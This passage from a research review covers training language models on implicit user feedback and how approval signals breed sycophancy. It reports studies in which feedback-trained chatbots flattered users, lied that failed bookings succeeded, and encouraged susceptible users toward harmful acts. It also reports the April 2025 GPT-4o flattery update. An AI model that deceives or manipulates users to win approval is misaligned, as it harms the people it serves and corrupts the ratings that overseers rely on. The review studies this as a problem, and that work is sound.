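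The main experiment used WildFeedback, about 20,000 WildChat conversations selected for their many user reactions. About 6,000 ended after one reply, so they gave no feedback to learn from. The rest gave about 50,000 exchanges. Training on these improved Qwen3-8B on all five benchmarks. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares replies, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts, while two versions of Olmo 3 mostly made small gains.

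The replies in these logs came from older GPT models, so the trained models learned from complaints about those models' mistakes. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the same replies cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval when trained on random WildChat conversations instead of the selected ones, but it lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts. Messages unrelated to the previous reply did little damage because they barely changed the probabilities. For example, the signals were close to zero when a user asked for an email and then for 27 times 4.

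Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue theoretically that the method increases the user's hidden reward, under assumptions they call highly stylised. One is that the model uses Bayes' rule to infer the earlier reply from the later message. Taken literally, this would reverse the signal. Suppose an assistant gives long and short answers equally often, and users reply "too long" to half of the long ones and 1% of the short ones. By Bayes' rule, an answer that drew "too long" has a 98% probability of being long, so the complaint would make long answers more likely. The method works because the model follows the instruction to use the message as a guide, so the case for it rests on the experiments.

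The same signal can adapt a model to one person. In one test, a language model played a user who preferred short, casual replies suitable for a beginner, and reacted to each answer. After 50 exchanges, the same language model, acting as judge with the same description of the user's taste, preferred the adapted model's replies more than 85% of the time. When the user's preference flipped after 250 exchanges, the adapted model soon reversed what it had learned.

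### Credit for one step of a conversation

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the next user message to assign credit within a long conversation. It treats everything the agent does between two user messages, including tool use, as one unit and scores that unit by the user's reaction. A unit gets +1 if the user confirms, closes the conversation or supplies information the agent requested. It gets −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind, and 0 if the user's answer is vague.

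These reactions supplement the final result. The agent attempts each task several times, and the method compares both the result and the reaction at a given turn with the average across attempts, each divided by its standard deviation. The credit for a step is

$$A = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\, A_{\text{reaction}}$$

Suppose two of four attempts at a booking succeed, so the outcome term is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. At the second turn, the user challenges the agent in one of the successful attempts and reacts well in the other three. The reaction term is then about −1.7 for the challenged step and +0.6 for the others, and these terms count at half weight. The challenged step gets $1 - 0.87 = 0.13$, so training hardly reinforces it even though the booking succeeded. A well-received step in a failed attempt gets $-1 + 0.29 = -0.71$, a milder penalty than the other steps in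 that attempt might deserve.

This could solve a problem the hotel assistant has had from the beginning. If it asks whether anything else matters and the user mentions the job interview, the question earns +1 immediately, before anyone knows how the night went. But an assistant might also learn to ask for details it doesn't need, since any answer counts as progress, even a useless one.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on nine sets of customer-service tasks, in which software checks whether the agent left the records in the right state. Reaction credit raised average success from 34.7% to 40.6% for an 8-billion-parameter agent and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter agent, in three training runs each. Most of the gain came from two sets of telecommunications tasks. On one of them, the larger agent's success rate rose from 26.3% to 83.6%. Without those two sets, the larger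 agent's average rose by only about 0.4 points and the smaller one's by 2.7. In the telecommunications tasks, users carry out steps on their own phones and report whether they worked, so their next message describes the direct result of the agent's advice, whereas an airline customer can't see whether the agent has changed the right booking.

The timing of the reaction also mattered. In single runs with the smaller agent, crediting each reaction to a step next to the correct one, or making it positive or negative at random, gave slightly worse results than using no reactions.

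However, the users were language models that produced a hidden label with every message, such as "confirm" or "challenge solution". Zhao and colleagues read the reaction from that label, which real people don't provide. Real people also react differently. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Simulated users gave far more praise, volunteered more about themselves and caused fewer misunderstandings. Two versions of GPT-4o-mini wrote more than 400 words per conversation, while real users wrote 150. A model trained on real users' messages came much closer to real patterns of feedback, so better simulations are possible. The results on personal style and customer service still need testing with people.

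### Silence, refusals and vague questions

All these methods assume that the next message is evidence about the reply before it. When there is no next message, the silence is as ambiguous as it is in a click log, and neither WildReward nor the hindsight method uses these cases for training. Leaving them out could favour incomplete replies. If a full list of hotels with prices and parking ends the conversation, it adds nothing to the data, while a shorter list that prompts "Great, which ones have parking?" can count as positive engagement. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Clicks, copied text or return visits might help distinguish satisfied users from frustrated ones, but interpreting these signals also requires assumptions.

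A complaint about a correct refusal is evidence that the user didn't get what she wanted, but a developer may not want to act on it. Such cases are rare. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies in both of their collections, and were about equally common whether or not users then complained. But even a few can greatly affect a reward model. When Peng and colleagues left their 572 corrections out of a dataset of 186,000, the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy at preferring a justified refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. However, including the corrections lowered its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request from 97.0% to 72.0%.

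The opposite error occurs when users praise a reply that should have been a refusal. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and many in one collection came from people praising a model for breaking its rules. The WildReward repair applies only to negative reactions, so it would leave this praise in place, along with praise for flattery. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, so that the model could discount some requests, but they didn't test this. With either method, the developer has to decide which reactions to ignore and can't infer that from the users' messages.

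When a question is vague, the user's follow-up can look like a correction even though the reply contained no mistake. For example, someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets a good one, and then says it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model judge whether real negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer checked some of these judgments and agreed with most of them. The rest of the feedback may be useful for adapting to one person but misleading as general training data. WildReward did not filter its training data this way, so it could give a good recipe a low score.

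The methods can score clarifying questions differently, even when a question may be the best reply to a vague request. If the assistant asks about dietary needs and the user answers "vegan", Zhao and colleagues' method rewards the question. The hindsight method adds "vegan" to the prompt before it recomputes the probabilities. With the answer already in the prompt, the question could become less likely and get a negative signal. A reply like "Yes, vegan" might have the opposite effect because it implies that someone asked. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiment on clarifying questions.

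## Clicks, copies, session length and gaze as training signals

Many users leave a chat without commenting on the answers. Someone may copy an answer into a document and close the window, or read half of it and never come back. A service can log such actions without asking the user for anything. They are harder to interpret than a comment like "that's wrong", because people do each of them for several reasons and many satisfied users do none of them.

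### Copied code and uncopied advice

Suppose an assistant writes code for 1,000 users and gives advice to another 1,000, and 80% of each group are satisfied. Satisfied users copy code half the time, since they need to paste it somewhere, but they copy advice only one time in twenty. Assume too that nobody copies an answer they dislike. The copy rates are then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.05 = 4\%$$

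The log contains no confirmed failures, a problem known as missing negatives. Users liked the answers they copied, but the uncopied answers could be good or bad. Of the 600 users who didn't copy their code, 400 were satisfied, so a developer who treated every uncopied answer as a failure would be wrong about those 400.

The other problem is that the two kinds of answer differ in propensity, as correct answers and warm goodbyes did with hearts. Users like code and advice equally, but copy rates make code look ten times as good. An assistant trained on these rates might start adding code to answers where nobody needs it.

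If the developer knows the propensities, dividing the copy rates by them removes the distortion, since $0.40/0.5$ and $0.04/0.05$ both equal 80%. Each copied piece of advice then counts as twenty satisfied users, so a small error in the propensity can change the estimate a lot. If the developer believes that satisfied users copy advice 10% of the time instead of 5%, the estimate for advice drops to 40%. Chance also affects the advice estimate more. With 100 answers of each kind, the standard error is about 10 percentage points for code and 39 for advice.

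The propensities aren't in the log either, so the developer would again have to survey a random sample of users.

### ImplicitRM's four groups

ImplicitRM, a method that Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tries to learn satisfaction and propensity together from the log alone. It assumes that a copy requires both a satisfied user and one inclined to copy, which divides users into four groups. In the example, the groups have these sizes:

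| Group | Copies the answer? | Code | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied, inclined to copy | Yes | 400 | 40 |
| Dissatisfied, would have copied a good answer | No | 100 | 10 |
| Satisfied, not inclined to copy | No | 400 | 760 |
| Dissatisfied, not inclined to copy | No | 100 | 190 |

The developer can recognise only the first group. ImplicitRM therefore trains two models, one for the chance $p$ that a user is satisfied with a reply and one for the propensity $e$. The chance of a copy is $pe$, and training looks for the values that make the log most likely. With $y_i = 1$ for a copied reply and 0 for any other, it tries to maximise

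$$\sum_i \Big[ y_i \ln (p_i e_i) + (1-y_i) \ln (1 - p_i e_i) \Big]$$

It does so indirectly, by alternating between two steps. The first estimates the chance that the user behind each uncopied reply was satisfied:

$$w = \frac{p(1-e)}{1-pe}$$

For code, the true values give $0.8 \times 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.67$, which matches the 400 satisfied users among the 600 who didn't copy. The second step treats the reply as 67% a success and 33% a failure, and adds

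$$-w \ln p - (1-w)\ln(1-p)$$

to the reward model's loss. A copied reply has $w = 1$. The propensity model learns in the same way, and the improved models then produce new estimates of $w$.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased under certain conditions, meaning that on average it equals the loss the developer would compute if every user's true satisfaction were known. The main condition is that the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct. This is demanding because those estimates depend on $p$ and $e$, which the method is trying to learn. The proof also assumes that users are always satisfied with replies they copy, and that for a given reply the inclination to copy is independent of satisfaction.

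A copy rate of 40% determines only the product $pe$. Satisfaction of 80% with a propensity of 50% fits, and so does satisfaction of 50% with a propensity of 80%. If training reaches the second pair, then $w = 0.5 \times 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.17$, and the updated satisfaction is $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.17 = 0.5$, the same as before. The log contains no information that would move the estimate towards the right answer. If the method learned about code and advice separately and started with equal guesses for $p$ and $e$, it would settle on 63% satisfaction for code and 20% for advice. More data would not help, just as it could not separate a user's reward from her consistency in inverse reinforcement learning.

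A neural network learns from different kinds of reply together, so patterns across replies may favour one explanation over another. A developer can also assume, for example, that users' propensity to copy depends only on the kind of request. Copy rates would then correctly rank answers within each kind, such as code or advice, but comparing code with advice would still require outside information, such as a survey.

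### Simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on simulated feedback rather than real copies or clicks. They took three public datasets with labels for helpfulness, overall quality or severity of harm, and divided the replies into good and bad. To simulate copying, they hid the labels of all the bad replies and some of the good ones. On the helpfulness data, ImplicitRM's predictions explained 31% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 28% for the best rival method and 12% for a model that treated every unlabelled reply as bad. On the harm data, the figures were 79%, 75% and 55%.

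These results suggest that the method handles missing negatives well, but they are much weaker evidence that it handles unequal propensities. According to the appendix, the researchers chose at random which good replies would keep their signal in the simulation, so every good reply had the same chance of being copied. The data therefore had no differences like the one between code and advice. Accuracy fell when the researchers froze the propensity model, and they conclude that propensities varied between replies. But freezing the model could also lower accuracy because its average propensity is wrong.

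The team then used the reward models to train two language models to respond safely. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave responses to a set of harmful requests that were safe 93% of the time with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best competing method and 84% with the simple model. However, the simulated users had approved of harmless replies, whereas real people who ask for harmful instructions would presumably copy the replies that contain them.

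### Where readers point and look

Readers often move the mouse even when they copy nothing. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers ask language models about topics the workers had probably heard of but didn't know well. A website recorded each worker's mouse position and used her webcam to estimate where she was looking, about ten times a second. The dataset has 1,336 questions from 59 workers. For 695 of the questions, the worker saw replies from two models side by side and chose the better one.

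Trained reward models predicted these choices from the text correctly about 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that accuracy was low because the replies came from strong models and rarely contained errors obvious to someone new to the topic. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 50 features, such as how far the worker got in each reply and how long they spent on it. It was right 64% of the time. Workers tended to finish the replies they liked. Mouse data was more informative than gaze data, as accuracy fell to 61% without mouse data and 63% without gaze data. One reason is that readers have to move the mouse to the text box to scroll through a long reply.

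The 64% accuracy may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the 50 features using the whole dataset, including the examples they later tested the classifier on. With all the features, accuracy was 61%. The workers also knew they would have to compare two replies, which may have changed how they read.

Chang and colleagues next used the predicted choices to train eight small language models by direct preference optimization. GPT-4.1-mini rated replies from 1 to 10, and the table shows how far each model's average rose above its level before this training, averaged over the eight models:

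| Source of the preferences | Accuracy at predicting choices | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |

The standard error of each gain is about 0.05. The largest gain did not come from the most accurate classifier, and the researchers suspect that the classifier with gaze data had fitted noise. They attribute the small gain from the workers' own choices to the training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the workers' choices. In a small human check of 30 prompts and one of the eight models, raters found a significant improvement from training on mouse and gaze data. They did not judge the version trained on mouse data alone.

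The classifier also can't score a reply that nobody has read, since it needs the reader's movements as input. Each new round of training would require showing new replies to people and recording their movements. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

### Replies that keep people talking

Earlier researchers looked for signals in the conversation itself. A user who keeps chatting or writes at length may have liked the last reply. This inference would often be wrong for a hotel assistant, because a successful booking gives the user a reason to stop. It is more plausible for chatbots that people use for company or entertainment.

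*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) tested several such signals on logs of BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. The logs contained 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from users. For each signal, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a reply would produce it. The chatbot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one with the highest score. Crowd workers compared these replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and a language model checked them for undesirable qualities.

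| Signal the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses against ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 5 words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that users were likely to answer made the chatbot's replies more provocative, but no better. Pang and colleagues suggest that an unfriendly message can annoy someone into responding. Using the joy signal halved the share of controversial replies, although they note that a chatbot trained this way might also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice. They could not train an effective classifier to predict how many more messages a user would send, probably because one reply has too little influence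 on the length of a conversation.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested similar signals on live users. Their company, Chai, runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot drew four possible replies at each turn and showed the one that a reward model scored highest. One reward model predicted whether the user would continue. Another predicted whether she would accept the reply without pressing a button to regenerate it, and a third predicted both together. For thirty days, separate groups of new users talked to the chatbot with one of these reward models or with none. The changes below are relative to the group with none:

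| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margin of error on the last column is about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is unlikely to be chance. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised return visits least. Asking for a new reply is closer to a judgement of the reply than staying in the chat is, which may be why training the chatbot to avoid such requests raised return visits more. Conversation length also depends on things other than the reply. When Irvine and colleagues delayed the chatbot's answers by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

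### Replies the old system never gave

Most logs come from a system that the developer wants to replace. Suppose the hotel assistant asked about noise in only 10 of 10,000 logged conversations, and the new policy would always ask. To estimate how well the new policy would do, the developer can weight each logged reply by

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

where the two terms are the chances that the new and old policies give reply $y$ in situation $x$. If the old policy asked once in every 1,000 conversations, the ten conversations with the question each get a weight of 1,000 and the rest get 0. The estimate depends entirely on ten users. If the old assistant never asked, the denominator is zero, and any score that a reward model gives the question is a guess based on other replies.

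Training makes the problem worse because it favors replies with high estimated values. If 100 unfamiliar replies are all worth 0, and their estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. The policy will therefore prefer that reply to a familiar one worth 1. A system that learns only from a fixed log can't correct the estimate by trying the reply.

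*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019) trained chatbots on 14,232 logged exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. Rewards were computed from the logs after the conversations had ended. The chatbot earned reward when users expressed positive sentiment, had long conversations, wrote long messages or laughed, which was measured by counting each "ha". It also earned reward for asking questions and for staying close in meaning to what the user had said. The chatbot chose each word from a vocabulary of 20,000, so the log covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sentences.

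Their main remedy was a KL penalty applied at each word, of the kind developers later used with reward models for language models. It keeps the policy close to a language model trained on ordinary conversations rather than to the log itself, but sentences likely under that model are also more likely to resemble those in the log. The researchers also estimated future reward several times, with random parts of the network switched off, and used the lowest estimate. These estimates tend to vary widely where the log has little data, so using the lowest one discourages the policy from choosing words in those cases.

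Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum number of words, many of which made no sense together. One of its replies began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting." With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Crowd workers chatted with the systems and rated them on five qualities, with a maximum total score of 35. The best version with the penalty averaged 14.7, and the basic version without it averaged 11.9.

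Jaques and colleagues then trained a separate chatbot on each signal. The one trained on sentiment was rated highest, at 15.4, compared with 13.6 for conversation length and 13.0 for both laughter and users' explicit votes. They conclude that implicit signals work better than explicit feedback, but the margins of error for sentiment and votes overlap. Users had also voted so rarely that the comparison reflects the amount of feedback more than its quality. The trained chatbots drew more positive reactions, and so earned more reward, than the language model they started from, but people did not rate their quality any higher.

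### Behavioural signals in deployed assistants

Companies have recently reported using behavioural signals in a supporting role. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The developers trained a model to predict whether a user would send another message within ten minutes. They found such signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they kept annotators' comparisons as the main reward and used this prediction, like the predicted thumbs-up, only to help select replies for training. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement in week-long experiments with randomly chosen users, by up to 19.4% on one measure. The experiments tested whole versions, so they don't show how much the behavioural signals contributed.

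An assistant for choosing over-the-counter medicines has a purpose closer to the hotel assistant's. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) reports that the medicine assistant's developers used offline logs to train it to ask about symptoms before recommending anything. It now serves thousands of people a day. On the production data, a 32-billion-parameter model asked better questions than a 7-billion-parameter one, although the advantage of size had levelled off on a much smaller research dataset. The developers judged the result by comparing the new assistant with the old one on live traffic for four weeks, rather than relying on logs.

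Such experiments are slow, and a company can run only a limited number at once. Xuanyi Li (*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, 2026) tested whether an engagement classifier could replace some of them at Meta. The classifier scored the replies that different versions of a deployed assistant gave to a fixed set of prompts. Li compared these scores with what had happened when real users tried those versions. The raw score pointed in the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons from eight experiments. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed effects and false alarms, was only 34%.

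Li also built a version that used results from earlier live experiments to convert score differences into expected changes in engagement. He fixed this conversion before the eight experiments began. This version reached 81% on the same measure and never predicted the wrong direction of change. A classifier trained on user behaviour can therefore help compare new versions, but this one needed the earlier live results to do so. Even the corrected score predicts only engagement, which can rise without the replies becoming more helpful.

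## When users' approval and users' interests diverge

A reward model can predict users' reactions accurately and still train a system badly, because those reactions may reflect any of four things. *Approval* is how the user feels about a reply just after reading it, which a thumbs-up records. *Continued use* is whether she writes again or comes back. *Task success* is whether she got what she asked for. Her *interest on reflection* is what she would choose if she knew how each reply would turn out and had time to think. Nobody can observe this last one directly, though a developer can ask her about it later.

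Suppose the user in Cambridge mentions her interview, then writes, "The £60 room by the station is fine. I sleep through anything." The assistant has access to reviews in which guests complain about night trains. In reply A, the assistant books the room and calls it a smart choice. In reply B, it mentions the trains, offers a quiet room for £12 more, and asks which she wants.

| Target | Better reply | Reason |
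|---|---|---|
| Approval | A | She gets her room and a compliment. |
| Continued use | B | She has to answer the question. |
| Task success | Neither | Both lead to a booking that meets her stated constraints. |
| Interest on reflection | Probably B | The trains may wake her, unless she really does sleep through anything. |

Continued use favours the better reply here only by luck, since an assistant that asked ten pointless questions would get even more messages.

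Reply A is an example of *sycophancy*, the tendency of a system to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, because agreeing with a user who is right is fine.

### How a 55% preference becomes a habit

Suppose that when a user holds a false belief, people prefer a reply that agrees with it to one that corrects it in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing reply then scores $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$ higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training enlarges such a gap.

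They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each reply's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Adding up the probabilities of all agreeing replies, and of all correcting ones, gives

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{new}}(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{start}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

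where each $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's replies of that kind. If every agreeing reply scores exactly 0.2 more than every correcting one, the last fraction is $e^{0.2/\beta}$. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20% of the time before training will agree 23% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 93% with $\beta = 0.05$. People's preference stays at 55% throughout.

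Picking the highest-scoring of several replies has a similar effect. In this example, this method picks an agreeing reply whenever the model produces at least one, however small the gap is. That happens 59% of the time with four replies and 97% with sixteen.

Real scores vary within each group, so the effect is usually less simple. It is also small if the starting model almost never agrees with the error. With $\beta = 0.1$, an agreement rate of 0.1% would rise only to 0.7%. A majority preference for agreement doesn't always produce a score gap in its favour. If 60% of people prefer the agreeing reply in nine pairs but only 1% do in a tenth pair, the average log-odds is about −0.09, and mild optimisation would favour correction.

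Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophantic replies. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample made the model agree with the user more often on those prompts and less often on the rest.

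### A judge whom the reply can change

A user rates a reply after it has affected her. The assistant can raise her rating by giving a better answer, or by making her think that a bad answer was good. Training rewards both equally, because the developer's software receives only the rating. In reinforcement learning terms, the user is part of the environment, and her beliefs and mood are part of the state that the assistant's actions change. In Pong, by contrast, the player can't influence how points are counted. Leike and colleagues counted influencing the people who give feedback as a form of reward tampering.

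In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 800 people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot and had them discuss a real conflict from their own lives with it for eight turns. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they also rated its replies 9% higher in quality.

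Two more experiments, with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in a conflict, found larger effects on both judgements. Telling participants that the advice came from a person rather than an AI system made no significant difference to those judgements, and neither did a warmer or more mechanical style. All three experiments measured intentions, so they don't show whether anyone failed to apologise.

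### How much flattery people like

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other systems to say that the system they chose gave the most useful advice.

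More flattery doesn't always help. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one language model with four personas: objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic and ordinary. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time with the objective persona, 59.6% with the ordinary one and 8.7% with the strongly sycophantic one. They then randomly assigned people to a persona in two studies, one in which 200 people discussed policy and another in which 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

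Participants found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly above the ordinary model. Approval varied between personas even though the quality of the final emails, as graded by a language model, did not differ significantly.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found a similar limit. Participants rated replies to people in personal and work conflicts. Ratings were higher for neutral or affirming replies than for critical ones, but fell when the replies became sycophantic. In most conditions, the most flattering replies also seemed less warm.

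These results may be compatible if people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy being flattered. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, the non-sycophantic replies told people they were in the wrong, so they compared agreement with disagreement rather than mild praise with heavy praise. If so, training on approval could remove useful criticism without making the assistant sound obviously flattering.

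### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an obviously flattering update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

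The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they can favour agreeable replies.

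Giving user ratings more weight can make the combined reward favour flattery. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the flattering reply loses by $0.24 - 0.10 = 0.14$. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, it wins by $0.20 - 0.18 = 0.02$, and optimisation can then enlarge that small advantage.

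OpenAI has not published its weights or a test of the ratings' separate effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes it simply to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The tests before release did not reveal the problem. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measure much the same thing as the new reward, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the reward was misleading. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users, a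 decision it later called wrong.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Both accounts appeared within days of the withdrawal, so they contain no evidence about how well these changes worked.

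### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied a more extreme version of the problem in simulation, five months before the GPT-4o update. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards that had already had safety training. In most settings, a copy of the same model played the user and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones, and repeated the process.

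In one setting, similar to the hotel example, the assistant tried to make a booking, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it told them about the error. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as though nothing had happened, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In other settings it learned to agree with extreme political views and to leave out the risks when users were considering harmful actions.

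In a therapy-like setting, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made only a small share of users willing to reward the chatbot for giving it. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users were independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to treat everyone else properly.

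The best-policy formula helps explain why rarity gave so little protection. It applies to each prompt separately, so if the prompt reveals which kind of user is asking, it doesn't matter how many other users would dislike the reply. Having fewer training examples from rare users may slow learning, but it doesn't change which reply earns the most reward.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations worked better, but only in some settings. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant then learned to discourage people from booking, which was harder to detect. Training often left scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, including when 2% of users were susceptible.

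All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose what these users would reward, so the results show what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real people give it. The researchers acknowledge that the setting about harmful actions was unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned problematic behaviour.

More recent studies test parts of this result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models fixed messages from users with particular traits, written to invite the model's agreement. Putting the user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. However, a past conversation with a different kind of user also raised it, so the models were not just adapting to the current user. When Han and colleagues trained a model on real users' heart reactions, they found that it said needless goodbyes, but they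 did not find manipulation. However, they broke down their live results by type of conversation, which could easily hide a harm limited to a few susceptible people.

### Annotators are not neutral either

Not all sycophancy comes from users' ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences made the model more sycophantic in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the behaviour was already present once the model had learned to imitate example replies. On a test of excessive validation and similar behaviour, the three models scored between 41% and 53% before that stage and between 75% and 84% after it.

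These models learned preferences from fixed sets of replies, so the study doesn't test what happens when a company keeps training on its own users' ratings. It does show that removing those ratings would still leave a good deal of sycophancy.

Annotators can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often the preferred reply in a dataset agreed with the user more than the rejected reply did, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was 10.6 points for paid crowd workers playing the user's part, 8.6 for visitors to a public comparison site, and 1.5 for annotators from five countries in a project on diverse values. Much of this preference was for agreeing with claims where agreement was appropriate, such as correct factual statements.

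For moral claims that the researchers' grader considered invalid, the site's visitors favoured more agreement by 23.4 points and the crowd workers by 3.4, while the international annotators favoured less agreement by 2.3. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge replies to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they share the mistake in the prompt. The visitors' result fits this conjecture but doesn't establish it, since the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions.

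AI judges have the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed them. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasised these values.

One advantage of using annotators is that a model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it, as Williams and colleagues point out, so it can't tailor its replies to that person's weaknesses. A user's messages often reveal her weaknesses. But only the user finds out later whether the model's advice was good. If a company ignored every user's thumbs-down, it would avoid some flattery but lose many justified complaints.

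### Remedies and the evidence for them

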